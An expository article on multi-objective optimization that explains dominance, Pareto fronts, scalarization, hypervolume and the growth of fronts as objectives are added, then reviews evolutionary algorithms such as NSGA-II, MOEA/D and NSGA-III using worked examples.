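# Approximating and summarizing Pareto fronts with many objectives

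## Objectives, dominance and the Pareto front

Multi-objective optimization is the study of choices that have to be good in more than one respect. For example, a drug should be potent and cheap to make, with few side effects. Each measure used to score the candidates is an *objective*, and anything a person could choose, such as a design, plan, policy or trained model, is an *option*. Usually no option is best on every objective, so the calculation produces a set of options called the Pareto front. An option is left out of this set only if another option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The front is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, though *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) notes that Francis Edgeworth had the idea earlier. The person or body that picks an option from the set, or approves a pick, is the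 *overseer*.

### Five flats

Suppose a tenant scores five flats from 0 to 10 on size and on quiet, where higher is better. A cost such as rent would enter with its sign reversed. Many textbooks minimize everything instead, which changes only the sign. The last two columns are used later.

| Flat | Size | Quiet | Which flat dominates it? | Light | And with light added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
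| A | 9 | 2 | none | 3 | none |
| B | 6 | 6 | none | 4 | none |
| C | 2 | 9 | none | 2 | none |
| D | 5 | 4 | B | 8 | none |
| E | 1 | 8 | C | 6 | none |

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If fᵢ(x) is the score of option x on objective i, then x dominates y when fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every i and fⱼ(x) > fⱼ(y) for at least one j. Flat B is both larger and quieter than D, so B dominates D. Similarly, C dominates E. Nothing dominates A, B or C. Moving from A to B gains four points of quiet and loses three of size, and the definition doesn't determine whether that trade is worthwhile. Options that nothing else in the set dominates are *non-dominated*, and the scores of all the available non-dominated options make up the *Pareto front*.

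The filter is attractive because it assumes so little. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines the front as the set of options that could be best for someone whose satisfaction rises with every objective, whatever the exact formula. A tenant who cares mostly about size and one who cares mostly about quiet will both find their flat among A, B and C, so neither loses anything when D and E are removed.

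Now the tenant also scores the flats on light. D is the brightest of the five and E the next brightest, so B no longer dominates D, C no longer dominates E, and all five flats are on the front. An extra objective gives every dominated option another chance to beat the options that dominate it, while a non-dominated option stays non-dominated unless another option exactly ties with it on all the earlier objectives. Fronts therefore grow as objectives are added. In the test problems in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021), the share of options on the front rose from under 5% with two objectives to over 99% with twenty.

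### Turning several scores into one

The oldest way around the problem is *scalarization*, which means combining the scores into one number, usually a weighted sum, and choosing the option with the highest. With a *weight vector* of 0.7 for size and 0.3 for quiet, A scores 6.9, B scores 6.0 and C scores 4.1, so the tenant takes A. If all the weights are positive, the winner can't be a dominated option, because any option that dominated it would have a larger sum.

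It is tempting to conclude that by trying every possible weight vector one could collect the whole front. That is wrong, and three points are enough to show it. Keep A at (9, 2) and C at (2, 9), but lower B to (5, 5). B is still non-dominated, being quieter than A and larger than C. Put weight w on size and 1 − w on quiet:

- A scores 2 + 7w.
- C scores 9 − 7w.
- B scores 5, whatever w is.

At w = 0.5 both A and C score 5.5, and at any other weight one of them scores more, so B never wins. On a graph, B sits in a dent in the front, below the straight line from A to C. Maximizing a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler in from the upper right, at an angle set by the weights, until it touches a point. At every angle, the ruler touches A or C before it reaches B. With B back at (6, 6), it lies above the line and wins, but only for weights between 3/7 and 4/7.

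According to theorems in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), some weight vector reaches each non-dominated option if the attainable scores, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set, meaning one without dents. If the set is not convex, parts of the front may be unreachable with any combination of weights. In an experiment in *SURF* (2026) on two dented fronts, evenly spaced weights returned only the two end points.

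Other scalarizations can find options in dents. The best known, the Chebyshev scalarization, measures how far each option falls short of an ideal point, here (9, 9), the best available score on each objective. It then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, A falls short by 7 on quiet and C by 7 on size, but the lowered B falls short by only 4 on each, so the rule picks B. On the same two fronts in *SURF*, it found 16 distinct points. However, it can return an option that another option ties on one objective and beats on the rest. Emmerich and Deutz describe the standard fix, which is to add a very small weighted sum as a tie-breaker.

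The dent does little harm when a policy may randomize and only the average over many runs matters. Hayes and colleagues point out that mixtures of the options that weighted sums can find are then enough to match everything on the front. For example, tossing a coin between A and C gives (5.5, 5.5) on average, which is better than the lowered B on both objectives. But a tenant who moves once gets one flat or the other, not the average, and a patient would probably object to a treatment chosen at random.

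### Measuring a whole front

Anyone who writes a search algorithm needs a way to tell whether one set of options is better than another. The usual measure is *hypervolume*. If we plot the flats with size on the horizontal axis and quiet on the vertical axis, we can draw a rectangle from each flat back to the corner at (0, 0). The rectangle covers every pair of scores that the flat matches or beats. The hypervolume of the set is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

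For A, B and C (with B at its original 6 and 6), the area is 48. Adding D does not change it, because D's rectangle lies inside B's. Removing B alone reduces the area by 16, and removing either A or C alone reduces it by 6. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume. The same calculation works for more than three objectives, but the shapes can no longer be drawn.

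Hypervolume is among the most used measures of its kind, and *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) explains why. If one set of options is better than another in the sense of dominance, its hypervolume is always larger, and only measures based on hypervolume have this property. The reverse does not hold, because a larger hypervolume shows only that the other set is not better in that sense. Hypervolume also depends on the position of the corner. If the corner moves from (0, 0) to (2, 2), A and C contribute nothing. An engineer can use hypervolume to track a search's progress, but a tenant learns very little from a value of 48.

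### When preferences come in

Dominance cannot choose between A, B and C, so at some point somebody's preferences have to. Emmerich and Deutz distinguish three times at which they can enter:

- *Before the search* (a priori). The overseer states weights or some other formula, and the computer looks for the single best option.
- *After the front is known* (a posteriori). The computer finds the front, or a sample of it, and the overseer chooses with the trade-offs in view.
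- *In alternation with the search* (interactive). The overseer looks at one or a few options and says what should improve, the computer returns new ones, and the exchange repeats.

Some authors count pruning as a separate approach. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) describes it as cutting a large front down to a small representative set to avoid overwhelming the person choosing.

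Most people can't reliably state their preferences in advance, although doing so would take the least work. Weights are hard to choose. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), written at a food-delivery company that makes such trade-offs daily, notes that a weight's effect depends on the scales and units of the objectives. *Why Use Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization in Chemical Process Design?* (Miettinen and Hakanen, 2017) retells an example in which someone chooses a spouse from three candidates on five objectives. The weights match the chooser's priorities, yet the weighted sum selects the candidate who is *worst* on the objective with the largest weight. This can happen when objectives overlap, because several related ones can together outweigh the most important one.

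More fundamentally, the overseer may not have formed preferences yet. Someone who has never seen what is feasible may ask for too much or settle for too little, and *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) warns that preferences stated from limited knowledge can be inaccurate and misleading. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) argues for choosing after the front is known, because the overseer can then form a preference based on the available trade-offs.

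Hayes and colleagues study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from a numerical reward. They argue that an engineer who combines safety, cost and output into one reward, then adjusts it until the resulting behaviour seems acceptable, is working partly by guesswork and is also settling a question of values that may belong to a government. In their industrial example, the first study of a clutch controller used a single reward covering speed and smoothness and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining the two and found better controllers than the first had reported.

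A fixed weighting also hides the trade-off after a decision has been made. In another of their examples, a household robot smashes a vase. If its owner asks why it did not swerve, a robot with a single reward can report only that swerving would have lowered the expected total reward by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have made the breakage almost impossible but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then object that the estimate looks wrong, or that a small risk of bumping into the dog seems worth taking.

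Computing the front first isn't always the right approach. Hayes and colleagues themselves say the full front is typically too large and may require too much computation, and they advise using whatever is already known about the overseer's wishes to shrink it. Miettinen and Hakanen argue for alternation because it lets the overseer learn what is possible without comparing hundreds of options, most of them of no interest.

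Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, object to the dominance filter itself. Dominance assumes that more of each objective is always better, or always worse, but people often want a target value, such as a certain staffing level or temperature. A tenant who wants a flat of size 5, because anything larger is a burden to heat, might prefer D to B, but the filter has already removed D. Özer and Wolfert constructed six small problems with two objectives each, and in three of them the best option was not on the front under any combination of "more is better" and "less is better". These examples disprove any general guarantee that the best option is on a front, though Özer and Wolfert caution that three out of six is not a failure rate for real problems.

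This can be fixed by making the objective the tenant's satisfaction with the size instead of the size itself. More is then better again, and the option with the highest weighted sum of satisfactions cannot be dominated, for the reason given earlier. But someone then has to ask about preferences before the search, which computing the front first was meant to avoid. And where two people want opposite things from the same quantity, each needs a separate objective. Two of the six problems have two people and two quantities, so the fix gives them four objectives instead of two.

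### Why four is "many"

*Visualising Evolution History in Multi- and Many-Objective Optimisation* (2020) defines a *many-objective* problem as one with four or more objectives, and *An Efficient Evolutionary Algorithm for Few-for-Many Optimization* (2026) uses the same threshold. Emmerich and Deutz give three reasons for it. First, ordinary two- and three-dimensional plots can no longer show the front. Second, some of the standard calculations become very slow. For example, the time to compute hypervolume grows faster than any polynomial in the number of objectives, unless P equals NP. Third, the share of solutions that are non-dominated approaches 100% as objectives are added. Only the first reason has much to do with the number four in particular, and even on that basis Miettinen and Hakanen would set the threshold lower, because they think only a two-objective front can be visualized naturally.

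Real problems can have many objectives. Hayes and colleagues cite an analysis of military purchasing that lists about seventeen for buying a tank. With two objectives, an overseer can see from a curve how much size they would have to give up for a little more quiet. What can the overseer learn from a front with five, ten or twenty objectives, when hardly any option is dominated and nobody can draw the front?

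## How many options survive as objectives are added

For random scores, a short calculation shows how fast dominance stops ruling options out. Take two flats and score them on size, quiet, light and so on, m objectives in all. Suppose exact ties never happen and a flat's score on one objective is unrelated to its score on any other. The first flat then has an even chance of winning each comparison, so it wins all m of them with probability 1/2^m. The second flat has the same chance of winning them all. The chance that one of the two dominates the other is the sum:

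1/2^m + 1/2^m = 1/2^(m−1)

If scores on different objectives are independent, each extra objective halves the chance that one of two randomly chosen flats dominates the other. The chance is 1 in 2 with two objectives, 1 in 4 with three, and 1 in 512 with ten. In general, it is 1 in 2^(m−1) with m objectives, the formula Allmendinger and colleagues start from. The formula holds whether the scores cluster around an average or spread out evenly, because dominance depends only on which flat scores higher on each objective.

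### From two options to a thousand

An option is excluded from the front if any other option dominates it, and in a set of 1,000, each option has 999 others that could. The size of the front therefore depends on the number of options as well as the chance that one option dominates another.

Let A(n, m) be the average number of non-dominated options among n random ones with m unrelated objectives. With a single objective only the best option survives, so A(n, 1) = 1. For more objectives, line the options up from best to worst on the last one. The option in place k can lose only to the k − 1 options ahead of it, since it beats everything behind it on that last objective. An option ahead of it dominates it if it also wins on the other m − 1 objectives. The option in place k therefore survives if it is non-dominated among the first k options on those m − 1 objectives. On average A(k, m−1) of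 the first k options are, and each of them is equally likely to be one, so the chance is A(k, m−1)/k. Adding up these chances along the line gives a recurrence:

A(n, m) = A(1, m−1)/1 + A(2, m−1)/2 + … + A(n, m−1)/n

In 1978, Jon Bentley and colleagues published a recurrence for the expected number of nondominated options among n random options, assuming independent objectives and no ties. For two objectives, the expected number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 options. Dividing the two-objective value for k options by k, then summing over k from 1 to n, gives the three-objective value. Repeating this step gives the values for more objectives.

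| Objectives | Chance that one of two options dominates the other | Average number of survivors among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 29 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 157 |
| 7 | 1 in 64 | 401 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 765 |
| 12 | 1 in 2,048 | 902 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 999 |

In the row for ten objectives, a given rival dominates a given option with probability 1 in 1,024, so an option has on average about one rival that dominates it. Most options, 765 of them, have none. The average is still about one because options with poor scores all round have many rivals that dominate them.

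For unrelated objectives, dividing the recurrence's result by n gives the exact probability that a solution is non-dominated within a population of n. Allmendinger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no exact formula for this probability and left it to future work, but Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, call such formulas well known.

### How many options the filter needs

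The table holds the number of options at 1,000. If the number of options grows while the number of objectives stays fixed, the share that survives shrinks towards zero. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, quote the standard approximation for the size of the front with n options and m objectives, (ln n)^(m−1)/(m−1)!, where ln is the natural logarithm. The approximation is accurate only when n is very large. For 1,000 options and ten objectives it gives 99 survivors, but the true average is 765. According to the recurrence, the dominance filter removes half of the options only if it starts with roughly 10,000 of them for ten objectives, or roughly 200 million for twenty, which is more than most overseers will ever have.

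Jacobovic and Zuk proved that, for large n, an option's chance of surviving rises from near 0 to near 1 as the number of objectives passes ln n, which is about 7 for 1,000 options. Some dominated options remain well beyond that point. Ilienko and Jin showed that the last of them disappear at about 2.885 × ln n objectives, or 20 for 1,000 options. This is because, with m objectives, a rival dominates a given option with probability 1/2^m. There are n(n − 1) ways to pick an option and a rival, so the average number of dominating pairs is n(n − 1)/2^m, which falls below one when 2^m exceeds about n². Even with a million options, dominance therefore rules out almost none once there are 40 objectives.

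The number of dominated options also varies from one random set to the next. Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026) found in *From Gaussian to stable and back* that in very large sets this variation follows a bell curve over most of the range below the limit. In a narrow band, from about 2.315 × ln n to 2.462 × ln n objectives, the variation instead comes mainly from the occasional exceptionally good option that dominates an unusually large number of others.

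When scores are coarse, it takes more objectives before a typical option survives. Suppose each objective is pass or fail, with even odds. A typical option passes half of its objectives, and a rival dominates it by passing those and at least one more. For n options with such scores, Jacobovic and Zuk put the threshold at 2.885 × ln n objectives, so with 1,000 options a typical one needs about 20 pass-or-fail objectives to survive, instead of 7 finely graded ones. Their proof counts an exact tie as a defeat, but their numerical results suggest that the threshold is the same under the ordinary definition of dominance. An overseer can therefore get a smaller front by rounding the scores, but this ignores small differences.

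### Counting every solution

Real options are not independent draws. Two building plans may differ only in their windows and so score alike on most objectives. Allmendinger and colleagues ran their experiments on *NK-landscapes*, a family of artificial problems from Stuart Kauffman's work in which solutions share parts in this way. A solution is a string of N binary digits, representing N yes-or-no decisions. Each decision contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the solution's score is the average of these contributions. K determines how much the decisions interact. With K = 0, a decision's contribution depends only on its own answer. With K = 3, it also depends on the answers to three others. The contributions are random numbers, with a fresh set for each objective, so researchers can add as many objectives as they like.

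The main experiments used 30 random problems with N = 10, K = 0 and 2 to 20 objectives. Ten decisions allow 1,024 solutions, few enough to score them all and find the exact front. The previous section's figures for the share of solutions on the front, under 5% with two objectives and over 99% with twenty, come from these problems. With seven objectives, the share was about half.

These fronts were somewhat larger than the 40% that the recurrence gives for 1,024 independent options and seven objectives. The likely reason is that solutions share parts, so a single improvement can make many of them dominated at once. If changing one decision from no to yes improves every objective, it does so in all 512 solutions with a no there, and all 512 are dominated. The average number of dominating pairs is the same as for independent options, but the pairs are concentrated on fewer dominated solutions,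 so more solutions survive.

Allmendinger and colleagues also drew random populations from these problems, since a search algorithm works with a population rather than the whole set. In populations of ten, about 30% of the solutions were non-dominated with two objectives, about 50% with three and more than 90% with six. The recurrence gives 29%, 51% and 89%. With twelve or more objectives, over 90% were non-dominated regardless of population size, so ranking by dominance gives a search algorithm very little basis for choosing between solutions.

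### What the larger fronts look like

The same study measured how similar the solutions on the front are to one another. Two random solutions differ on five of the ten decisions on average, regardless of the number of objectives. With few objectives, two solutions from the front differed on far fewer. An overseer could learn from such a front even without choosing a solution from it, for example by seeing that nearly all good solutions have a yes for the third decision. Above thirteen objectives, the front contained almost every possible solution, so its solutions differed as much as random ones and had no common pattern to learn from.

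The distance between two solutions, measured across all their objective scores, also grew almost linearly with the number of objectives. Solutions on the front were only slightly closer together than random ones. Allmendinger and colleagues expect this to make a good small sample of the front harder to find, because each sampled solution has to represent others that are further away.

Storing the front also takes more computing resources as objectives are added. A search program usually keeps an *archive*, a list of the non-dominated solutions it has found so far. It has to check each new solution against the archive, add it if nothing there dominates it, and delete any solutions the new one dominates. To measure the resources required, Allmendinger and colleagues raised N to 16 and fed all 65,536 solutions in random order to four archiving methods, with 3 to 20 objectives.

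With three or four objectives, a plain unordered list was the fastest, because the archive stayed short and most new solutions were soon compared with one that dominated them. With more objectives, two methods that arrange the archive as a tree, ND-Tree and Quad Tree, did best overall. Every method except the list uses dominance to skip comparisons, which saves time only while dominance is common. For each method, the time needed to process one new solution began to grow in proportion to the size of the archive somewhere between four and eight objectives. The archive tends to grow exponentially with the number of objectives, until it contains nearly every solution. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore expect the time to grow exponentially from about eight objectives on, whichever method is used. They caution that a real search finds better solutions over time, so tests that add solutions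 in random order may not be a good guide to running times in practice.

### When objectives rise and fall together

So far, a high score on one objective has been no evidence about the others. But in practice, larger flats tend to get more light, and central ones tend to be noisier. *Correlation* measures such links on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive when two scores tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when there is no such tendency. Allmendinger and colleagues did not vary the correlation between objectives, which they suggest as a subject for further work. Even so, small accidental correlations in their experiments made the results visibly depart from the formula for pairs.

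A moderate positive correlation between objectives greatly changes how many options survive. Suppose the scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) and every two objectives correlate at 0.5. Subtracting the second flat's scores from the first's gives m differences, one per objective. One flat dominates the other if all the differences have the same sign. The differences are also normal, centred on zero, and correlate with each other at 0.5.

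We can build a set of numbers with exactly these properties in another way. Draw m + 1 independent numbers Z₀, Z₁, …, Zₘ from a single bell curve and form Z₀ − Z₁, Z₀ − Z₂, and so on up to Z₀ − Zₘ. Any two of these have Z₀ in common, and Z₀ accounts for half of the variance of each, so they correlate at 0.5. Their signs therefore behave just like the signs of the differences between the flats. The advantage is that the signs are now easy to work out:

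- All m are positive when Z₀ is the largest of the m + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is 1/(m + 1).
- All m are negative when Z₀ is the smallest, which also has probability 1/(m + 1).

The chance that one flat dominates the other is therefore 2/(m + 1). For ten objectives this is 2/11, or 18%, compared with 0.2% when the objectives are unrelated. In a set of 1,000 flats, about 91 now dominate the average flat, instead of one.

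The chance also falls much more slowly as objectives are added. Going from ten objectives to twenty roughly halves it, whereas for unrelated objectives the same step divides it by 1,024. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020) worked out the general pattern while studying a problem about polynomials, in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*. If every pair of objectives has the same positive correlation ρ, the chance falls as m^(1−1/ρ), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is 1/m for ρ = 0.5 and 1/m³ for ρ = 0.25. For large m, any such power falls far more slowly than 1/2^m, the rate for unrelated objectives.

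### When objectives conflict

Negative correlation works in the other direction. For two normally distributed objectives, a nineteenth-century formula by Sheppard, which Pinasco and colleagues quote for the chance that two correlated numbers are both positive, leads to

chance that one option dominates the other = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

At ρ = 0.5 this gives 2/3, which matches 2/(m + 1). It gives 1/2 at ρ = 0, 1/3 at ρ = −0.5, and 0 at ρ = −1, because there every gain on one objective is a loss on the other.

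With three objectives, dominance already vanishes when each pair correlates at −0.5. If three people divide a cake and each cares only about the size of their own slice, any division that gives one person more gives somebody else less, so no division dominates another and every division is on the front. If nobody is favoured, the sizes of any two slices correlate at exactly −0.5. For m people the figure is −1/(m − 1). Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, point out that a correlation shared by all pairs of objectives can't go below that value.

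For ten objectives the limit is −1/9, or about −0.11. A scatter plot of two objectives with that correlation would probably show no visible relationship. But if every pair of the ten objectives has this correlation, no option dominates any other.

Verel and colleagues measured how correlation between objectives affects actual fronts. They modified NK-landscapes so that they could set the correlation directly, and used N = 18, which gives 262,144 solutions. They solved 30 problems for each combination of settings, with two, three or five objectives. The next table gives the front's size for two of the correlations. The counts are rough because the original figures are shares of all solutions, rounded to powers of ten.

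| Objectives | Correlation −0.2 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 26 solutions | about 3 solutions |
| 5 | about 26,000 solutions | about 26 solutions |

Five objectives that nearly agree produce a front about as large as two that conflict mildly, while five that conflict mildly produce one a thousand times larger. The degree of interaction between decisions, K, made little difference. Verel and colleagues also found that an archive with room for 100 solutions could always hold the whole front with two objectives, but with five it could do so only when the correlation between objectives was above about 0.5.

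Correlation also affects how much of the front can be found with weighted sums, the simplest way to explore it. As the previous section showed, a weighted sum cannot find an option in a dent of the front. At a correlation of 0.9, Verel and colleagues found almost no such options, so trying different weights would recover nearly the whole front. As the correlation fell and the objectives conflicted more, the front grew and weighted sums could reach a smaller share of it.

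A search may have trouble reaching the front. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) counted the solutions that no neighbouring solution dominates, where a local search can get stuck. With two objectives and K = 4, it found an average of 672 such solutions when the correlation between the objectives was 0.9 and 82,093 when it was −0.9.

Shang and Kitsuregawa (2013), who study how databases can compute fronts quickly, say that real-world data are more likely to have negative correlations. They call estimates of front size that assume independence meaningless for such data. One reason to expect negative correlations is that someone has often already discarded the bad options. An engineer doesn't submit a design that is worse than a colleague's in every respect, so the submitted designs differ mostly in what they give up. But some objectives measure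 nearly the same thing and have a strong positive correlation, and analysts can sometimes merge them. The number of objectives alone doesn't determine the size of a front, so an overseer who knows only that a problem has ten objectives can't tell whether a dozen options will survive or all of them.

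## Evolutionary search with many objectives

The experiments in the previous section used problems small enough for a computer to score every solution, but most practical problems are too large for that. For example, there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ ways to choose which of 500 items to pack. Engineers often search for good solutions with an *evolutionary algorithm*, a program that keeps a *population* of solutions, makes new ones by altering and combining them, and discards the weakest. With many objectives, it is hard to tell which solutions are the weakest.

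The best-known program of this kind is NSGA-II (Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II), which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule* (Doerr, Ivan and Krejca, 2024) calls it by far the dominant algorithm in practice, with over 50,000 citations.

### One generation of NSGA-II

NSGA-II repeats one cycle, called a generation, hundreds or thousands of times. With a population of N options, a generation has four steps:

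1. Make N new options by copying existing ones and changing them at random, usually after mixing parts of two. There are now 2N options.
2. Sort them into layers. The non-dominated options form layer 1. Set those aside, and the options that are now non-dominated form layer 2, and so on.
3. Fill the next population with whole layers, starting from layer 1, until a layer is too big for the places left.
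4. From that layer, keep the options with the largest *crowding distance*, which is meant to measure how much empty space surrounds an option. Break ties at random.

To find an option's crowding distance, NSGA-II sorts the layer by score on one objective, takes the difference in score between the option's two neighbours, and divides it by the range of scores in the layer. It repeats this for each objective and adds up the results. Options that come first or last in any of these orderings get an infinite distance.

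Of the five flats from the first section, scored on size and quiet, A, B and C form layer 1, and D and E form layer 2. If only two flats can be kept, NSGA-II keeps A and C because they are at the ends. B has a distance of 1 + 1 = 2, so it is dropped, even though it is the most balanced of the three.

Steps 2 and 3 move the population towards the front, while step 4 only spreads it out. But if layer 1 contains more than N options, it fills the next population by itself, and crowding distance determines which of its options survive. With many objectives, this happens within a few generations.

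### Experiments with more objectives

Ishibuchi, Tsukamoto and Nojima (2008), in *Evolutionary many-objective optimization*, measured the effect on the 500-item packing problem, where each item adds a random amount to every objective. They ran NSGA-II ten times for each of two, four, six and eight objectives, with a population of 100 and 100,000 generations per run. They tracked progress by the highest sum of all objectives for any option in the population.

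This total rose quickly only while fewer than half of the 200 options in each generation were non-dominated. With four objectives, that phase ended within about 50 generations. With four and six objectives the total later fell, and with eight it rose very slowly from the start. Meanwhile, the options kept spreading further apart.

Purshouse and Fleming (2003), in *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives*, traced the problem to crowding distance. They compared NSGA-II with a version that chooses at random within a layer instead of by crowding distance. Their test problem, DTLZ2, allows any number of objectives and has a known front, so they could measure the population's distance from it. They ran populations of 100 for 1,000 generations with 3, 6 and 12 objectives, and tried a grid of settings for how often and how strongly the program alters options.

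About 30% of a random starting population was non-dominated with three objectives, and about 80% with twelve. Within ten generations, the share was close to 100% in every case. Under many settings with crowding distance and six or twelve objectives, a thousand generations of search left the population further from the front than the random population it started from. This never happened without crowding distance.

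Purshouse and Fleming's explanation is that a space with many objectives has a lot of room for options that are far from the front but still non-dominated. Crowding distance favours these options because they are far from other options. Removing crowding distance isn't a good solution, because the population then tends to drift together onto a small part of the front.

Some settings worked well even with twelve objectives, although there were fewer of them. Settings that were standard for three objectives did badly. Purshouse and Fleming ran each setting only once, on a single test problem, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any individual result.

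### A proof that NSGA-II fails with three objectives

Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, proved that the failure can be extreme even on a very easy problem. In the benchmark OneMinMax, each option is a string of n binary digits, and the two objectives are the number of zeros and the number of ones. A string with more ones has fewer zeros, so no string dominates another and every string is on the front. The four-objective version cuts the string in half and counts the zeros and ones in each half. With n = 40, each half can have 0 to 20 ones, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of scores. The program only has to find and keep all 441.

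NSGA-II quickly finds the whole Pareto front when there are two objectives. Zheng and Doerr proved that with three or more, it almost certainly takes exponentially long, even if the population is larger than the front by any fixed multiple. During that time, the population is missing a constant fraction of the front.

The proof relies on counting ties. When NSGA-II sorts the options by one objective, many have the same score. An option in the middle of a run of equal scores has a gap of zero, so only the two options at the ends of each run can have a positive gap. With 21 possible scores, at most 42 options per objective can have a positive gap, or 168 across all four objectives. If the population is 1,764, four times the size of the front, each generation has 3,528 options to choose from. At least 3,360 of them have a crowding distance of zero, and NSGA-II fills nearly 1,600 places from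 these at random. If only one of these options has a particular combination of scores, that combination is lost about half the time.

With two objectives, the front has n + 1 points, and at most 4(n + 1) options have a positive crowding distance. *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2021) showed that a population of at least that size keeps every front point it finds. With four objectives, the number of options with a positive crowding distance still grows in proportion to n, but the size of the front grows in proportion to n².

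Exact ties are rarer when scores are finely graded, so this argument does not carry over directly to most engineering problems. However, Zheng and Doerr give an example of a flaw that doesn't depend on ties. Five options have these scores on four objectives:

| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Objective 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| W | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
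| X | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |
| Y | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| Z | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |

W and X are near-duplicates, and so are Y and Z, while V is far from all four. NSGA-II discards V first, although it would make more sense to discard one of the near-duplicates. V has the smallest crowding distance of the five, only 0.08, because on every objective its score of 100 lies between a 99 and a 101. Those scores belong to options that are far from V on other objectives. This can't happen with two objectives, because sorting non-dominated options by one objective also sorts them by the other in reverse, so each option has the same neighbours on both.

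Zheng and Doerr also ran NSGA-II on the 441-point front. Coverage rose at first and then stalled, and even a population of 112,896 had not found the whole front after 1,000 generations. GSEMO, a much simpler program, found all 441 points after scoring about 88,000 options on average. It keeps one option for every non-dominated combination of scores it finds, with no limit on the population. This works for 441 points, but on a large front the population becomes as unwieldy as the archives described in the previous section.

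### Repairing the crowding distance

Doerr and colleagues suggested changing only the last tie-break. Where NSGA-II would choose at random among options with equal crowding distance, their version chooses as evenly as possible from each combination of scores. They proved that, for any fixed number of objectives, this finds the whole front of OneMinMax and two similar benchmarks in polynomial time. The new rule took about ten times as long as random choice, but only 15% as long as sorting the layers.

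This rule would not save V, the isolated option in the example above, because V isn't tied with any other option. Zheng, Gao and Doerr (2024), in *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II*, changed the distance itself. Their version still sorts the options by each objective, but then finds the closest option further up the list, measuring closeness across all objectives at once. This raises V's distance from 0.08 to 8. On OneMinMax and three other benchmarks, they proved running times that grow no faster than those known for newer algorithms designed for many objectives.

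These theorems need a population at least as large as the front. For ten objectives and strings of 100 digits, the front of OneMinMax has 21⁵ points, or about four million. *Improved Runtime Guarantees for the SPEA2 Multi-Objective Optimizer* (2025) notes that the new tie-break's practical effect on NSGA-II is still unknown. It proves that SPEA2, an older alternative, chooses evenly without modification.

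### Splitting the problem into many scalarized ones

Another approach is to rely less on dominance. MOEA/D, which Qingfu Zhang and Hui Li published in 2007, solves many scalarized problems side by side:

1. Choose a set of evenly spread weight vectors.
2. Give each weight vector one option, the best found so far under a scalarization with those weights, such as the Chebyshev scalarization.
3. For each weight vector, take two options held by nearby weight vectors, combine them and change the result at random.
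4. Compare the new option with the ones the nearby weight vectors hold. Wherever it scores better under their weights, it replaces the old one.

A weight vector gives each option a single score, so one of any two options is better under that vector unless they tie. Selection can therefore still favour better options however many objectives there are. Sharing new options between neighbouring weight vectors saves effort, because similar weights tend to have similar best options.

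*Behavior of EMO Algorithms on Many-Objective Optimization Problems with Correlated Objectives* (Ishibuchi, Akedo and colleagues, 2011) compared MOEA/D with NSGA-II on the packing problem, averaging over 100 runs. With six unrelated objectives, MOEA/D's final options had a hypervolume 21% larger than NSGA-II's.

### Evenly spread reference directions

NSGA-III, which Deb and Himanshu Jain published in 2014, still sorts options into layers but replaces crowding distance:

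1. Rescale every objective so that an option's shortfall from the ideal point runs from 0 (the best score found) to about 1 (the worst on the front).
2. Draw lines from the ideal point in evenly spread *reference directions*. Each direction is a particular mix of shortfalls, such as half on size and half on quiet.
3. Assign each option to its nearest line.
4. Fill the remaining places one at a time, always from the line that has the fewest options so far.

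Even when all the options are non-dominated, the lines keep them spread over different trade-offs, and options far from the others get no special advantage.

The difficulty is that the number of directions grows quickly with the number of objectives. NSGA-III divides each axis into p equal steps and creates one direction for each way of sharing the p steps among m objectives. *The First Theoretical Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III* (2025) gives the count as the binomial coefficient C(m+p−1, p). With p = 12, this is C(14, 12) = 91 directions for three objectives and C(21, 12) = 293,930 for ten. The population usually needs to be about as large as the number of directions, so p = 12 is impractical for ten objectives.

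Using fewer divisions can leave no directions that point at balanced options. With three divisions, ten objectives have only 220 directions, but all of them are at the edge because each has a shortfall on at most three objectives. A direction with some shortfall on all ten objectives requires at least ten divisions, and ten divisions already produce 92,378 directions.

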